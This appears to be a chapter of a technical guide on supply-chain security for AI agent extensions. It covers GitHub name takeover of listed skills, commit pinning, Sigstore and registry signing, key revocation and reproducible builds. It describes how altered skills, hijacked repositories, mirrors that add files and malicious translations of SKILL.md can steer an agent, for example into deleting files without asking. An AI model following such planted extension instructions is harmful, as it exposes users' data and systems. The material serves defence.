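Catalogues such as skills.sh send users to the author's GitHub repository, so a listing is reliable only while the author controls that address. If Lena renames her GitHub account, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one. But someone else may then be able to register her old account name and create a repository called invoice-sorter there, and the catalogue's link would lead to that person's files. GitHub permanently retires the names of repositories that have passed a certain number of downloads, but the names of less popular ones can become available again.

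In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested how often this could happen to listed skills. They registered the abandoned account names and entered the repository names to check whether GitHub would allow them, without creating the repositories. They kept the accounts so that nobody else could use them.

Researchers found 121 skills that depended on seven vulnerable repositories. Skills.sh listed 77 of them, and another catalogue, SkillsDirectory, listed 44. Most had few users; the median on skills.sh was 25 downloads and the maximum was 2,032. The true number of vulnerable skills may be higher, because the researchers had to register each account by hand and so tested only repositories with at least five stars.

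AIR reports much larger figures for the same kind of takeover, with 925 skills already in use and 134,000 affected agents. These are a security vendor's own numbers, and they don't measure quite the same thing as the academic study. Holzbauer and colleagues counted skills that an attacker could have taken over, and didn't report that anyone had done so.

A commit pin protects users here, as long as the client checks it. The new owner of Lena's old address can't produce different files with the same commit hash, so the installation fails instead of delivering the new owner's code. Users of Gemini CLI would not get this protection, because the Gemini CLI variant of the Plugin4Shell flaw also works on GitHub and the new owner controls the repository.

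But a failed installation leaves the user without the skill. Holzbauer and colleagues found 21,800 listed skills that were no longer in the repositories their listings pointed to. They recommended that catalogues host the files themselves, as ClawHub does, and keep snapshots that nobody can change. If an unofficial mirror still has the pinned commit, the user can also take the files from there and check them against the hash without trusting the mirror's operator.

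### Blocking attacks and fixes alike

Pinning works best against an extension that starts out harmless and turns malicious later. The cloned Paperclip skills followed this pattern, as TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes. A user who pinned them before the attacker added the malicious guide on 11 July would have kept the harmless text, while one who first installed and pinned them on 12 July would have kept the malware.

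The same pin also blocks security fixes, and it can keep a user on a release that the author has withdrawn. For example, suppose that in one year invoice-sorter has one malicious release, which Lena removes after two days, and four releases that fix security flaws.

- An agent that updates immediately installs the malware but also gets every fix at once.
- An agent that moves its pin to the newest version every 30 days has about a 7% chance (2/30) of doing so during the two bad days. It waits an average of 15 days for each fix, which adds up to about 60 days with a known flaw if the waits don't overlap.
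- An agent that never moves its pin avoids the malware but keeps all four flaws.

The second policy looks better if the malware would steal every password on the machine and the flaws are hard to exploit, but worse if invoice-sorter opens PDFs from strangers and one of the flaws lets an attacker take over the computer through a PDF. A user can't know in advance which situation will arise, so a fixed schedule needs the same exception for urgent fixes as a waiting period does.

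Pins at least make it easier to check whether a fix is genuine. Red Hat advises plugin authors to combine lockfiles with Dependabot, a GitHub service that checks for new versions of the packages a project uses and proposes updates. The project then stays on its current versions until someone accepts an update. For a skill, the pin identifies the exact text the user already approved, so a reviewer can read only the sentences that changed. This review takes a few minutes for one skill but is hard to keep up for a hundred.

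Pinning the agent program needs the same care. A company that held Claude Code at an old version to avoid unexpected changes would also have kept the Plugin4Shell flaw.

### What a client should verify

When installing an extension, the client should require a full hash or commit, not just a version number, branch or tag, and should get it from somewhere other than the server that supplies the files. After the download, it should compute the hash or look up the commit of the files it received. If there is a mismatch, it should stop the install rather than show a warning that a user or an agent may click past. The client should apply the same rule to any packages the extension needs. It should also list the remote servers and instruction pages the extension depends on, since the pin doesn't cover them.

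The user's approval should then apply only to that hash, not to the skill's identity as it does now.

The client should treat an update as a new installation and keep the old version until the new one has passed every check. It should show the user what changed in the instructions and scripts, and whether the extension now asks for more access or contacts a new server. It should warn separately about a change in the repository's address or owner, because that may be the only visible sign of a takeover. The client shouldn't carry over the old approval just because the marketplace has replaced one pin with another.

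The client should check the files again each time it loads an extension, before the agent reads them. Claude Code copies each plugin into a cache on the user's machine, according to Anthropic's documentation. A check during installation can't detect later edits to that copy. The client can keep a list of hashes for all the files in the folder and check the files against it at each load, which takes a fraction of a second for a typical skill. An author could also sign such a list. Extensions that save their own data would have to store it in a different folder, or the check would fail after the first use.

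Loading is also the right time to check whether a skill has been withdrawn. According to The Next Web, people who had already installed one of the cloned Paperclip skills had to delete it by hand. A client that checked a current list of withdrawn hashes could have refused to load those skills. The list would need an expiry date to limit freeze attacks, and the client would need a rule for what to do when it can't get a new list. If it refuses to load anything, a network fault stops the user's work, but if it carries on, an attacker can keep a withdrawn skill running by blocking the list. A reasonable compromise is to keep running harmless-looking skills for a day or so but immediately stop those that can run commands or read passwords.

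## Signing: proving who released an extension

A pin works for only one version. When Lena releases invoice-sorter 1.5, Tom has no recorded hash to match it, so he needs another reason to believe the new files are hers, which a signature can provide. If Tom's client already has Lena's public key, it can check 1.5 and every later release, even from a mirror, without a new hash each time. A registry can also sign whatever it publishes, and a service called Sigstore can certify that the signer was logged in to a particular account.

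### Signatures by authors, registries and accounts

With author signing, the author keeps one private key for years and users obtain the matching public key. In Microsoft's *Tutorial 10 — Plugin Marketplace*, part of a toolkit for governing agents, the installer has a list of trusted authors' names and public keys. It checks the signature on a listed author's plugin before writing anything to disk. The plugin can come from any server, because the keys arrive separately. But somebody has to collect the keys, which is easy for five colleagues but hard for thousands of strangers in a public catalogue.

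What the author signs also matters. In the tutorial, the signature covers the plugin's manifest, which lists details such as the name, version, author and dependencies but includes no hashes of the code. If a mirror replaced the plugin's Python code and left the manifest unchanged, the signature would still be valid. The installer scans the code for risky modules, but the scan can't show who wrote the code.

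npm signs packages itself. According to npm's *About registry signatures*, each signature covers a package's name, version and hash together, so a mirror can't relabel Lena's genuine but faulty 1.3 as 1.4. Authors don't have to do anything, and a client doesn't need a separate key for each of them. The signature proves that npm published this file as this version of this package. It doesn't prove that Lena uploaded it. A thief with her password would get an npm signature too.

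Sigstore ties a signature to an account or an automated build instead of a key that someone has to look after.

| Signer | What a valid signature proves | Whether it survives a mirror | How the client learns whom to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author with a long-lived key | Someone with the author's key signed these bytes | Yes, if the mirror keeps the signature | The user collects each author's key |
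| Registry | The registry published these bytes under this name and version | Yes, if the mirror passes on the signature and the client has the registry's own key | The client ships with the registry's key or fetches it |
| Account or build, through Sigstore | Someone who controlled the account or build signed these bytes at a known time | Yes, if the mirror keeps the signature file | The user or a catalogue names the account or build |

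### How Sigstore signs and verifies a release

Suppose Lena signs invoice-sorter 1.5 with her GitHub login. Sigstore's *Overview* describes the process, which goes roughly as follows.

1. Her signing program generates a key pair in memory. The private key never reaches her disk or Sigstore's servers.

2. Lena logs in through GitHub. Google and Microsoft accounts also work. The program receives a signed token containing her email address. For an automated release, the build service supplies a token that identifies the build workflow instead.

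3. The program sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to Lena's email address for a short time, say from 14:00 to 14:10.

4. At 14:02, the program signs the release with the private key.

5. It sends the release's hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a public log, which records them with the time.

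6. The program destroys the private key, and at 14:10 the certificate expires.

Tom installs the release from a mirror six months later. His client computes the hash of the files and checks the signature with the public key in the certificate. It then checks that Fulcio issued the certificate. For this it needs Fulcio's root certificate and Rekor's public key, which it gets through TUF, the update system that PyPI has been trying to adopt. Five people from different companies and academic institutions hold the keys at the top of that system. Next, the client compares the times. The log entry is from 14:02 and the certificate was valid until 14:10, so it doesn't matter that the certificate has since expired.

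Finally, the client compares the email address and login provider with the ones it expected. Without this check, the others would offer almost no protection, because anyone with a GitHub account can get a certificate. A repackager could sign an altered invoice-sorter from his own account, and the signature, certificate and times would all pass the other checks.

None of these steps depends on the mirror being honest. The mirror can distribute the certificate, signature and log evidence alongside the release in one small file, called a bundle. But the user has to trust the login provider and Sigstore. Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges that Fulcio might issue certificates to the wrong person if someone compromised an account, a login provider or Fulcio itself. These certificates should appear in public logs, but Sigstore relies on account holders to look for them.

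### When the mirror supplies the key

npm's documentation presents registry signatures as protection against an attacker who controls a mirror. Whether they work that way depends on where the client gets the key. A change to npm's client by bdehamer (2023), in *fix: retrieve registry keys via TUF*, made it fetch npm's keys through Sigstore's TUF repository. For any registry that hasn't published its keys there, the client falls back to asking the registry's own address.

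If Tom has set npm to a mirror's address, his client looks for signing keys on that mirror. The mirror's operator could alter a package, sign it with a new key, and publish that key there. The client would then apparently report a valid signature. An honest mirror can pass on npm's original signatures, as the commercial package server Artifactory does, according to JFrog's *npm Client Implications for npm Audit Signatures*. To tell an honest mirror from a dishonest one, Tom's client has to check signatures against npm's key and ignore the mirror's.

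The check also runs only on request. npm's *Verifying registry signatures* tells users to install their packages and then run a separate command. In the discussion of bdehamer's change, one participant hadn't heard any complaints about an earlier, similar change and suspected that few people used the command. Another developer wrote, "People largely don't run anything that's not run by default."

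### NVIDIA's signed skills

Skills and plugins are folders, so a signature has to cover many files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that solves the same problem for AI models. The signing program lists every file with its hash, signs the list, and saves the result as a separate file. The format works with plain keys, company certificates or Sigstore accounts.

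NVIDIA adopted this format for its own agent skills in May 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the signature is a file called skill.oms.sig at the top level of the skill's folder, and by default it covers everything else in the folder. To check a skill, the user downloads NVIDIA's root certificate, installs a verification program and runs one command. NVIDIA describes the effort as a public experiment.

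If a mirror changes one word of a signed SKILL.md, the signature check fails. But NVIDIA's instructions have users download the root certificate from the same GitHub repository as the skills. Someone who gained control of that repository could replace both the skills and the certificate. A mirror that copied the whole repository could do the same if its users took the certificate from the copy. The certificate needs to come from a separate source, such as an agent program that already contains it.

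A mirror can also add harmful files to an extension without changing the signed ones. Suppose a signed script uses Python's standard csv module to read a spreadsheet, and a mirror puts its own csv.py next to the script. Python normally looks in the script's folder first, so it would run the mirror's code. For production, NVIDIA recommends strict verification, which should reject any folder with unsigned additions, but the example commands in its announcement include an option to ignore them.

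A valid signature can cover files that no scanner has read. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* puts signing after a security scan, a check for duplicates and a test of whether the skill improves an agent's work. The scan skips some parts of the skill's folder, including the evaluation files, but the signature covers them. The signature is meant to show that users have the folder NVIDIA approved for release.

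NVIDIA can use a single certificate because it both writes and publishes these skills. ClawHub has tens of thousands of skills by unrelated authors, so it would have to sign them itself as the registry or let the authors sign. If the authors sign, Sigstore accounts would work better than thousands of separate keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends these accounts as the default for signing models.

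A signed original doesn't help users who install by a route that skips the signature. Apache Magpie, a project that publishes agent skills, offers a signed release, but it also has marketplace entries, which it describes as a convenience that points to a Git tag. Users who want the signature have to install the signed release, which is less convenient.

### What the MCP Registry verifies

To list a server in the MCP Registry as io.github.lena/invoice-sorter, Lena has to log in to the GitHub account "lena". For a name based on a web domain, she has to pass a check through the domain's DNS records or website.

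She must also show that the package belongs to the record. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* requires an npm package to contain the server's registry name in its package.json file. A PyPI package must include the name in its README, where a hidden comment is enough. This stops a stranger from publishing a record under his own name that points to Lena's package. He can still copy her code, alter it, and publish it as a new package with a new record, and the registry would correctly verify that the altered package was his.

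These checks leave users of a copy with little to verify. The documentation describes no signature on the record, so a user of an aggregator sees Lena's name but must check the official registry to confirm it. The exception is MCPB, a format for ready-to-run servers, because its records must include the file's SHA-256 hash. The registry doesn't check this hash, but clients do before installation. A client with the official record can therefore take the file from any mirror, but an aggregator that supplied both the record and the file could alter the file and replace the hash to match.

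Clients could also use the registry's names to work out which signer to expect. A client installing io.github.lena/invoice-sorter could require a Sigstore signature from a build in one of lena's GitHub repositories, without keeping a list of keys. Users would still have to notice a lookalike name such as io.github.1ena. FakeGit had an account whose name differed from a real developer's by one character.

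### Why Agent Plugins 1.0 leaves signatures out

The Agent Plugins specification allows ten top-level fields in plugin.json, and none is for a hash or a signature. If an author adds such a field, clients must report it as unknown and ignore it. The author field is ordinary text, so a repackager can leave Lena's name there or type it in. Lena can put a signature file in the folder, but clients don't have to look at it.

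The omission is deliberate. Kirschner, a member of the steering committee, explains that a new feature should begin with a concrete need shared by several clients and evidence that their makers will implement it in the same way. Hou, Wang and Blount (2026) defend the decision on behalf of Google, which joined the project when version 1.0 came out. In *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, they argue that a code editor, a command-line tool and a managed company platform have different obligations to their users. For example, a company may allow only plugins from its own staff, while a hobbyist wants to try any plugin.

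API Evangelist's *Agent Plugins* objects that the specification standardises the structure of a plugin but not how to decide whether to trust it, "which is the harder half". Forkast objects that the business model, unlike the specification, isn't vendor-neutral. If each company creates its own kind of signature for its marketplace, an author may have to sign the same plugin several times, and some clients may be unable to verify a copy that others can.

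The argument from different obligations is a good reason not to standardise whom clients trust, but a weaker reason not to standardise the signature itself. The clients could agree on a filename and on how to list the hashes and encode the signature, and still trust different publishers. OpenSSF Model Signing already separates the two by leaving the choice of keys and certificates to its users. According to API Evangelist, the project lists signature verification as an open question for future versions.

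Discovery services, which help agents find extensions, may help prove who released them. The proposed *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) includes rules on publisher authority and verification. A user who gets a plugin's folder directly from a mirror would still need a signature distributed with the files.

### Which clients check by default

Claude Code apparently doesn't check plugin signatures by default. Anthropic's marketplace documentation describes checks on syntax, names and paths, but not on signatures. Claude Code does refuse to add a marketplace with the exact name of an official Anthropic one.

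It is unclear whether Codex, Cursor, VS Code or Gemini CLI verifies any signature by default. NVIDIA designed its skills to work in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, yet asks users to run the verification command themselves, which suggests that those clients don't run it automatically. Smaller agent tools and other software show that automatic checks are practical.

| Program | What happens without extra effort by the user |
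|---|---|
| Claude Code | No documented signature check |
| Codex, Cursor, VS Code and Gemini CLI | Unclear |
| OpenClaw | Since version 2026.4.8, an integrity check on downloaded plugin archives |
| Animus | Checks a signature if there is one; warns and installs if there isn't |
| Samuel | Checks Sigstore signatures during installation |
| Grafana | Checks plugin signatures at every startup |

OpenClaw's check is recent. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-42428* reports that earlier versions would install altered plugin archives without detecting the changes. OpenClaw also lets users supply an expected SHA-256 hash for its marketplace feed, but this only pins the catalogue to a specific version and doesn't identify who made it.

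Samuel, a small agent tool with its own plugins, had only a placeholder for its signature check in version 2.0. Samuel's *Signing* explains that real verification became the default in version 2.1. So a signature field in a lockfile doesn't prove that a program checks the signature. Grafana is a system-monitoring program, not an agent, but its *Plugin signatures* shows that a program can check all its plugins each time it starts.

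### A store that translates the instructions

Suppose a Chinese store translates SKILL.md in invoice-sorter 1.4 and leaves the script alone. Lena's signature covers the hash of every file, so it no longer matches the folder. It also wouldn't match if someone had changed the script to steal invoices, so users can't tell from the signature whether they have an honest translation or a malicious version.

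The store could avoid the problem by translating only its catalogue page. Current models can follow English instructions for a Chinese-speaking user, so the agent could read Lena's signed SKILL.md while the user read a Chinese description. The store could also offer a full translation for people to read, kept outside the skill's folder. The user would have to trust that it matched the agent's instructions, but a bad translation couldn't change them.

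Sometimes the agent needs the altered version, for example because the store has also adapted the skill to Chinese invoice formats. The store could then add its own signed statement, with contents such as these.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Altered copy | Hash of the complete file list for the Chinese version |
| Original | invoice-sorter 1.4, with the hash of the file list that Lena signed |
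| Files changed | SKILL.md |
| Kind of change | Translation from English, with Chinese invoice formats added |
| Translator | The person responsible, and any translation model used |
| Date | 3 June 2026 |
| Signer | The store |

The store would distribute this statement with Lena's original signature file and SKILL.md. Tom's client would first check the store's signature and confirm that the statement matches the folder. It would then check Lena's signature on her list of hashes and compare the two lists. If only SKILL.md differs, the client can show Tom that the script is exactly what Lena signed and that the store is responsible for the instructions.

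Existing formats could carry such a statement. In a discussion of OpenSSF Model Signing, ralphbean points out that its signatures already use in-toto, a general format for signed claims about software. Statements about how someone built a model or which components it contains can also use in-toto. That discussion had not settled how such statements should relate to the main signature. The project would also have to agree on names for entries like "original" and "files changed" so that different clients interpret them the same way.

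Tom would still have to trust the translator. If Lena wrote "ask before deleting duplicates" and the Chinese text means "delete duplicates", both signatures are valid and the agent may delete his files without asking. The short description at the top of SKILL.md must also be translated accurately, because the agent uses it to decide when to load the skill. Someone who reads both languages can compare the texts. A second model can translate the Chinese back into English, which should expose a clumsy addition. However, the model may miss a subtle one, or the text may contain instructions meant to mislead it.

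The statement also needs updating. If Lena withdraws 1.4, the store's signature on the translation remains valid, so the client has to look up the original's status as well as the store's. The store doesn't have to make any such statement, since ClawHub's licence lets it translate a skill and remove Lena's name.

### Stolen keys and revocation

Suppose a thief copies Lena's long-lived key on 10 March and signs a malicious 1.5 on 15 March. Lena notices on 20 March and revokes the key, which means announcing that nobody should trust it any more. Clients that receive the revocation will reject 1.5. They will also reject 1.3 and 1.4, which she signed honestly in January and February, unless they can verify when she signed them. They can't rely on the date in the signature, because the thief can put any date there, so they need a record of the signing time from someone other than the signer.

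Tom also has to learn that the key has been revoked. If he gets his list of revoked keys from the same mirror as his skills, the mirror's operator can keep serving him the list from 9 March. An expiry date on the list would limit how long this could go on, as it does for package indexes.

Even a legitimate key change can cause trouble. Corepack, a tool that downloads package managers for JavaScript projects, comes with npm's keys built in, so a mirror can't substitute its own. But after npm changed its keys, older copies of Corepack rejected genuine new releases. Vercel's *"Cannot Find Matching Keyid" Errors* (2025) advised users to update. Users can also turn off Corepack's check, which is a tempting way to get a broken build working. When the software company HashiCorp changed its key, its website displayed an outdated fingerprint, a short code for recognising the right key, and its engineers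 had to find and re-sign packages that still had old signatures. A client that has only the old key can't distinguish a legitimate new key from an attacker's. TUF deals with this by having the old keys sign the new ones.

Sigstore largely avoids the problem of stolen keys, because the private key exists only briefly. A thief needs Lena's login instead. If he has it for ten minutes, he can sign a malicious version 1.5, and the signature will remain valid after she changes her password, since the certificate was valid when he signed. Revoking the certificate would not help because it has already expired. Lena has to get clients to reject that release, which means clients need a current list of bad hashes rather than bad keys.

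Build identities have a further weakness if clients compare only names. The list of trusted signers shown in Animus' *Plugin signing* identifies each signer by the owner and name of a GitHub repository. Someone who took over Lena's abandoned account name could produce signatures that match the list. GitHub also gives each account a permanent number, and a client that compared this number would detect that the account was different.

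Long-lived signatures also depend on their cryptography staying secure. Many signatures once relied on SHA-1, but researchers can now make two files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a signature based on that hash can be valid for both. If somebody learned to forge signatures made with the algorithm Lena used, her three-year-old signature would no longer prove anything, because a forger could make an identical-looking one today. Short-lived certificates don't remove this risk, since users check the signatures long after the certificates expire. A publisher can prepare by signing important releases again with a second algorithm while the first is still secure. Clients have to support the second algorithm too, and npm's documentation lists only one accepted type, ECDSA P-256.

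### Copies without a signature

A mirror that can't forge Lena's signature can still delete it. The altered invoice-sorter then looks like any other unsigned skill, and the client can't detect the deletion unless it has a record that Lena normally signs her skills. npm's client treats missing signatures as an error only if the registry supplies signing keys, so a hostile mirror could try to avoid the error by supplying neither signatures nor keys. Animus would warn the user but still install the plugin, unless the user had turned on the option to require a trusted signer's signature.

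Android refuses to install unsigned apps. If an agent did the same with skills today, its users would have very few, because the format doesn't require signatures and most authors have never made one. The agent could still reject an unsigned update to a previously signed skill. For first installations, a catalogue could record which skills are signed and by whom, provided that the client gets this record from somewhere other than the mirror. A user who installs an unsigned skill anyway should see a plain warning that nobody has signed it, and the agent shouldn't be able to dismiss that warning for them.

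## Reproducible builds: linking a package to its source

A valid signature on invoice-sorter doesn't show that the package matches the public source. Malware on Lena's laptop altered version 1.6 before she signed it, so the signature was valid but the package didn't match. One remedy is a build attestation, in which the build service signs a statement of which source it used. The other is to have people rebuild the package from the public source and check whether they get the same file. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source, tools and instructions always give the same bytes.

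### A builder's signed statement

Suppose Lena stops building releases on her laptop and lets GitHub do it. Her repository contains a workflow, a list of commands that GitHub runs on a fresh machine for each release. The workflow copies the source, builds the package and uploads it to npm or PyPI. Both registries support trusted publishing, in which the workflow logs in with its own short-lived credentials, so Lena doesn't need a permanent upload password that someone could steal.

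The workflow can also upload an attestation signed through Sigstore. SLSA, a framework for securing software supply chains, defines a common format for attestations. According to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, an attestation in this format contains the repository and commit, workflow details, how the build ran, and the date it entered Sigstore's public log. npm introduced such attestations in 2023 and calls them provenance. PyPI followed in November 2024 with the PEP 740 standard. PyPI (2024) found that nobody could verify many of the old signatures package authors had uploaded, so it now rejects any attestation that fails a check during upload.

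SLSA also grades builds. At level 1, the package comes with a description of its build, which may be unsigned. At level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the description. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and prevents the workflow's own commands from accessing the signing key. The levels rate the build process, so a level 3 package can contain malware. Some papers on agent skills, such as *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026), still use an older four-level scale.

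An attacker who controls the workflow gets a genuine attestation. In a 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision, attackers released two malicious versions through the project's own workflow and two more with an upload token. A client could have detected the versions uploaded with the token because they lacked the project's usual attestation, but this check would have missed the two released through the workflow. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers.

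An attestation made in good faith can also point to the wrong source. The attestation for version 1.5.2 of freezegun, a Python testing library, gave the commit that started the release workflow, but a later commit changed the version number. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) describes a rebuild from the attested commit that produced version 1.5.1 instead.

### Why the same source can give different files

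A rebuild tests the builder's statement instead of relying on it, but many harmless details can change the result. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) identifies 185 causes of such differences in 134 packages from npm, PyPI and the Rust and Ruby registries. A coding agent did much of the work. It had to correct each suspected cause, rebuild the package and check whether the match improved.

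| Cause | Times found | What happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different versions of build tools or dependencies | 47 | The tools generate different code | Pin them in a lockfile |
| The release workflow edits the source | 38 | The package contains changes that the commit lacks | Commit the changes before building |
| The workflow generates extra files | 28 | The standard build command doesn't create them | Make them part of the standard build |
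| Timestamps | 18 | The archive contains the time of the build | Use the commit's date |
| Different packaging folders | 14 | The build packs files from a different temporary folder | Use a fixed folder |
| Unstable order or content | 4 | Files or generated tables differ between runs | Sort them |

Different compiler versions caused the mismatch in tidesurf, a Python package. Its author built it with Cython 3.2.3, but the source didn't specify a version, so the rebuild used 3.2.6 and produced different C code. Timestamp mismatches are easier to fix because many build tools read the date from a standard setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH.

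Rebuilders also have to find the right commit. They usually look for a Git tag that matches the version number. This method failed for 15% of 2,984 popular PyPI packages in a test described in the July report of Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes such builds.

### When two files are close enough

The strictest check compares the two files' hashes. If the hashes differ, rebuilders can use diffoscope, a program that unpacks both files and lists the differences. Solarin and colleagues accept three kinds of match: identical bytes, identical files inside archives that differ in details such as timestamps, and files that differ only in a fixed list of items that don't run as code.

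On PyPI, many more rebuilds match the published package when the comparison is looser than byte-for-byte. Dietrich and White used two rebuilding tools, Macaron and Google's OSS Rebuild, on 10,449 releases without compiled components. Macaron rebuilt 68.0% of them and OSS Rebuild 56.5%, but only 15.4% and 19.1% of those rebuilds were byte-identical to PyPI's file. Many of the differences in the rest were in packaging records, such as the name of the build tool. Dietrich and White's own comparison program ignores selected differences of this kind, as well as comments and formatting in Python code. Among rebuilds whose source matched the original, 60.2% of Macaron's and 78.9% of OSS Rebuild's were equivalent to the published package by this comparison.

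Ignoring documentation when comparing agent extensions is dangerous. Solarin and colleagues' loosest match allows differences in documentation and package descriptions, which is reasonable for an ordinary library because the computer runs only its code. But an agent acts on SKILL.md, and may also follow installation steps in a README. A rebuilder should therefore require an exact match for all text an agent might read, even if it ignores timestamps.

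### Two rebuilders test a mirror's copy

In an invented example, Lena releases version 2.0 of invoice-sorter as an MCP server on PyPI. Tom downloads it from a mirror. Two organisations, one in Germany and one in Brazil, rebuild packages independently.

1. Each rebuilder downloads the source of version 2.0 directly from Lena's repository and checks that it has the right commit hash.

2. Each installs the build tools listed in Lena's lockfile, sets the build date to the commit's date, disconnects the machine from the network and builds the package.

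3. Each signs the resulting hash together with the package's name, version and commit.

4. Tom's client computes the hash of the mirror's file, gets the signed results from both rebuilders and compares them. If it can reach PyPI, it also looks up the hash there.

The hashes below are shortened.

| Mirror | PyPI | Germany | Brazil | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7c41 | 7c41 | 7c41 | 7c41 | The mirror's file matches Lena's source |
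| b920 | 7c41 | 7c41 | 7c41 | Someone altered or damaged the mirror's copy |
| b920 | b920 | 7c41 | 7c41 | The mirror copied the release faithfully, but Lena's build added something or the rebuilders missed a step |
| 7c41 | 7c41 | 7c41 | b920 | The Brazilian rebuilder has a different setup, or someone has tampered with it |

Tom can accept the file in the first row without PyPI, because two rebuilders got the same hash from the source. Rebuilds therefore help people who depend on a mirror because they can't reach the registry. In the third row, checks of Lena's signature and PyPI's hash would both have passed.

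The rebuilders must be independent in more than location, because two that download the same poisoned compiler will produce the same poisoned package. In its June report, Reproducible Builds (2026) cites a paper in which Muto and Suzaki make this objection and propose recording which files a build actually reads.

The same report describes two working systems. A demonstration for Debian, a Linux distribution, intercepts every package download and requests signed confirmation from two independent rebuilders before installing anything. The package's dependencies must pass too. DevGuard, a German security project, builds its container images (programs packed with everything they need to run) on both GitHub and a German government platform, then compares the hashes.

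### How many packages pass

Reproducibility is much more common where one organisation controls the builds.

| Source | Who normally builds | Attestations | Rebuild results |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | Authors | 51.4% of popular and 25.9% of randomly chosen packages that release regularly | About 27% of sampled packages without attestations and 53% of those with them matched in one of the three ways |
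| PyPI | Authors | 17% of uploads in 2025 | About 11% of popular releases without compiled components were byte-identical |
| Debian | Debian's servers | Not comparable | About 90% reproducible |
| F-Droid | F-Droid's servers | Not comparable | About 79% of versions that had once been reproducible were still byte-identical |

The attestation figures measure different things. PyPI (2025) counts uploads, so active projects count for more. Santos-Grueiro's npm sample includes only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years. Solarin and colleagues checked the latest release of each package, including abandoned ones, and found attestations on only 2.0–6.6% of packages, depending on the registry.

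The npm rebuild figures combine two rates from Solarin and colleagues' experiment. Among packages without attestations, the rebuild finished for 50.9%, and 52.9% of those matched. With attestations, the rates were 72.4% and 73.2%. Most of this advantage doesn't come from the attestation itself, since rebuilding the same attested packages without using their attestations lowered the share that matched by only 1.5 percentage points. Projects that adopt attestations probably also have more orderly builds. The experiment left out packages without a link to a public repository, so the rates for the whole registry would be lower.

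A failure to match a package to its source is weak evidence of tampering, because the result depends heavily on the tool. Of 600 packages from npm, PyPI and the Rust registry, Solarin and colleagues' program verified 55%, while OSS Rebuild verified 26%.

Debian's figure comes from *AROMA+* (2026), a study of Java packages that uses Debian and Linux for comparison. In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps a new package out of the next release if rebuilders can't reproduce it, and blocks updates that make a package unreproducible, though Debian (2026) allows exceptions.

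F-Droid is an Android store for open-source apps. Unlike the Chinese stores, it builds each app from source. When an app is marked as reproducible in its settings, F-Droid compares its own build with the developer's and publishes the app only if they match. A separate server rebuilds apps after publication and posts the results.

Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had passed F-Droid's test between 2018 and early 2026. They rebuilt 83.7% of them, and 94% of those rebuilds were still byte-identical. Missing dependencies caused about 76% of the failures, and missing source code caused another 10%. A rebuilder therefore needs to test a release soon after publication or keep copies of everything the build uses.

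Python itself isn't the obstacle to reproducible builds on PyPI. In Nix, a package system that specifies the whole build environment, 98.28% of Python packages were reproducible in April 2023, up from 27.64% in December 2017, according to *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025).

### Whether installers and mirrors use attestations

PyPI's check at upload doesn't protect someone who downloads an altered file from a mirror. As far as is known, pip doesn't check attestations during an ordinary installation. npm's optional command for verifying registry signatures also checks attestations.

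It is unclear whether the main mirrors of PyPI and npm keep attestations. PyPI serves them from a separate address, so a mirror that copies only the index and the package files would omit them. Anyone can test a mirror by requesting the attestation for a package that has one on PyPI. If the mirror lacks it, Tom can get the attestation from PyPI or a colleague and check the mirror's package against it, because the attestation contains the file's hash. However, *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that these attestations show who built a file, not which registry distributed it.

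Since November 2025, pnpm, an alternative to the npm installer, has offered an optional check that refuses a release if it has weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release of the same package, for example because its attestation is missing. Santos-Grueiro tested the check on 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, and it flagged 17. Attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past it by adding their own evidence, because pnpm checks only that evidence exists, not that it points to the right repository. The check also blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. In 14 cases the cause was a legitimate security fix to semver, a widely used library, that a maintainer had uploaded by hand.

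A hostile mirror could probably avoid pnpm's check by removing the evidence from every version. As with signatures, the client needs a list, from a source other than the mirror, of the packages that should have this evidence.

### Skills, packaged servers and remote servers

A skill that contains only text has no build step. The store only has to sort the files by name, give them all the same date and permissions, and pack them with fixed compression settings. Anyone with Lena's commit can then make an identical archive. Git sometimes changes line endings on Windows, so the packing rules must also specify line endings. The same method works for scripts that run directly from their source, such as most Python scripts.

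This can work well for packages that are mostly source code, such as those in Rust's registry. Rust's standard packaging tool usually puts the commit hash inside the package. Of the Rust packages without attestations that Solarin and colleagues managed to rebuild, 87.4% matched, the highest rate among the four registries. The match would fail if a store added anything to the archive. Even a large official store can break reproducible builds, as Google's Play Store did for the messaging app Signal, according to Reproducible Builds (2025).

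Linking a packaged MCP server to its source requires rebuilding it. Servers in plain Python are the easiest to rebuild, while the output for compiled components depends on the exact compiler and its settings. Some developers distribute servers as container images, which are harder still. The February report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a study by Solarin of 2,000 GitHub repositories with instructions for building containers. Only 56% produced an image, and 2.7% of those were byte-identical when rebuilt. Changes to the build setup raised that share by 18.6 percentage points.

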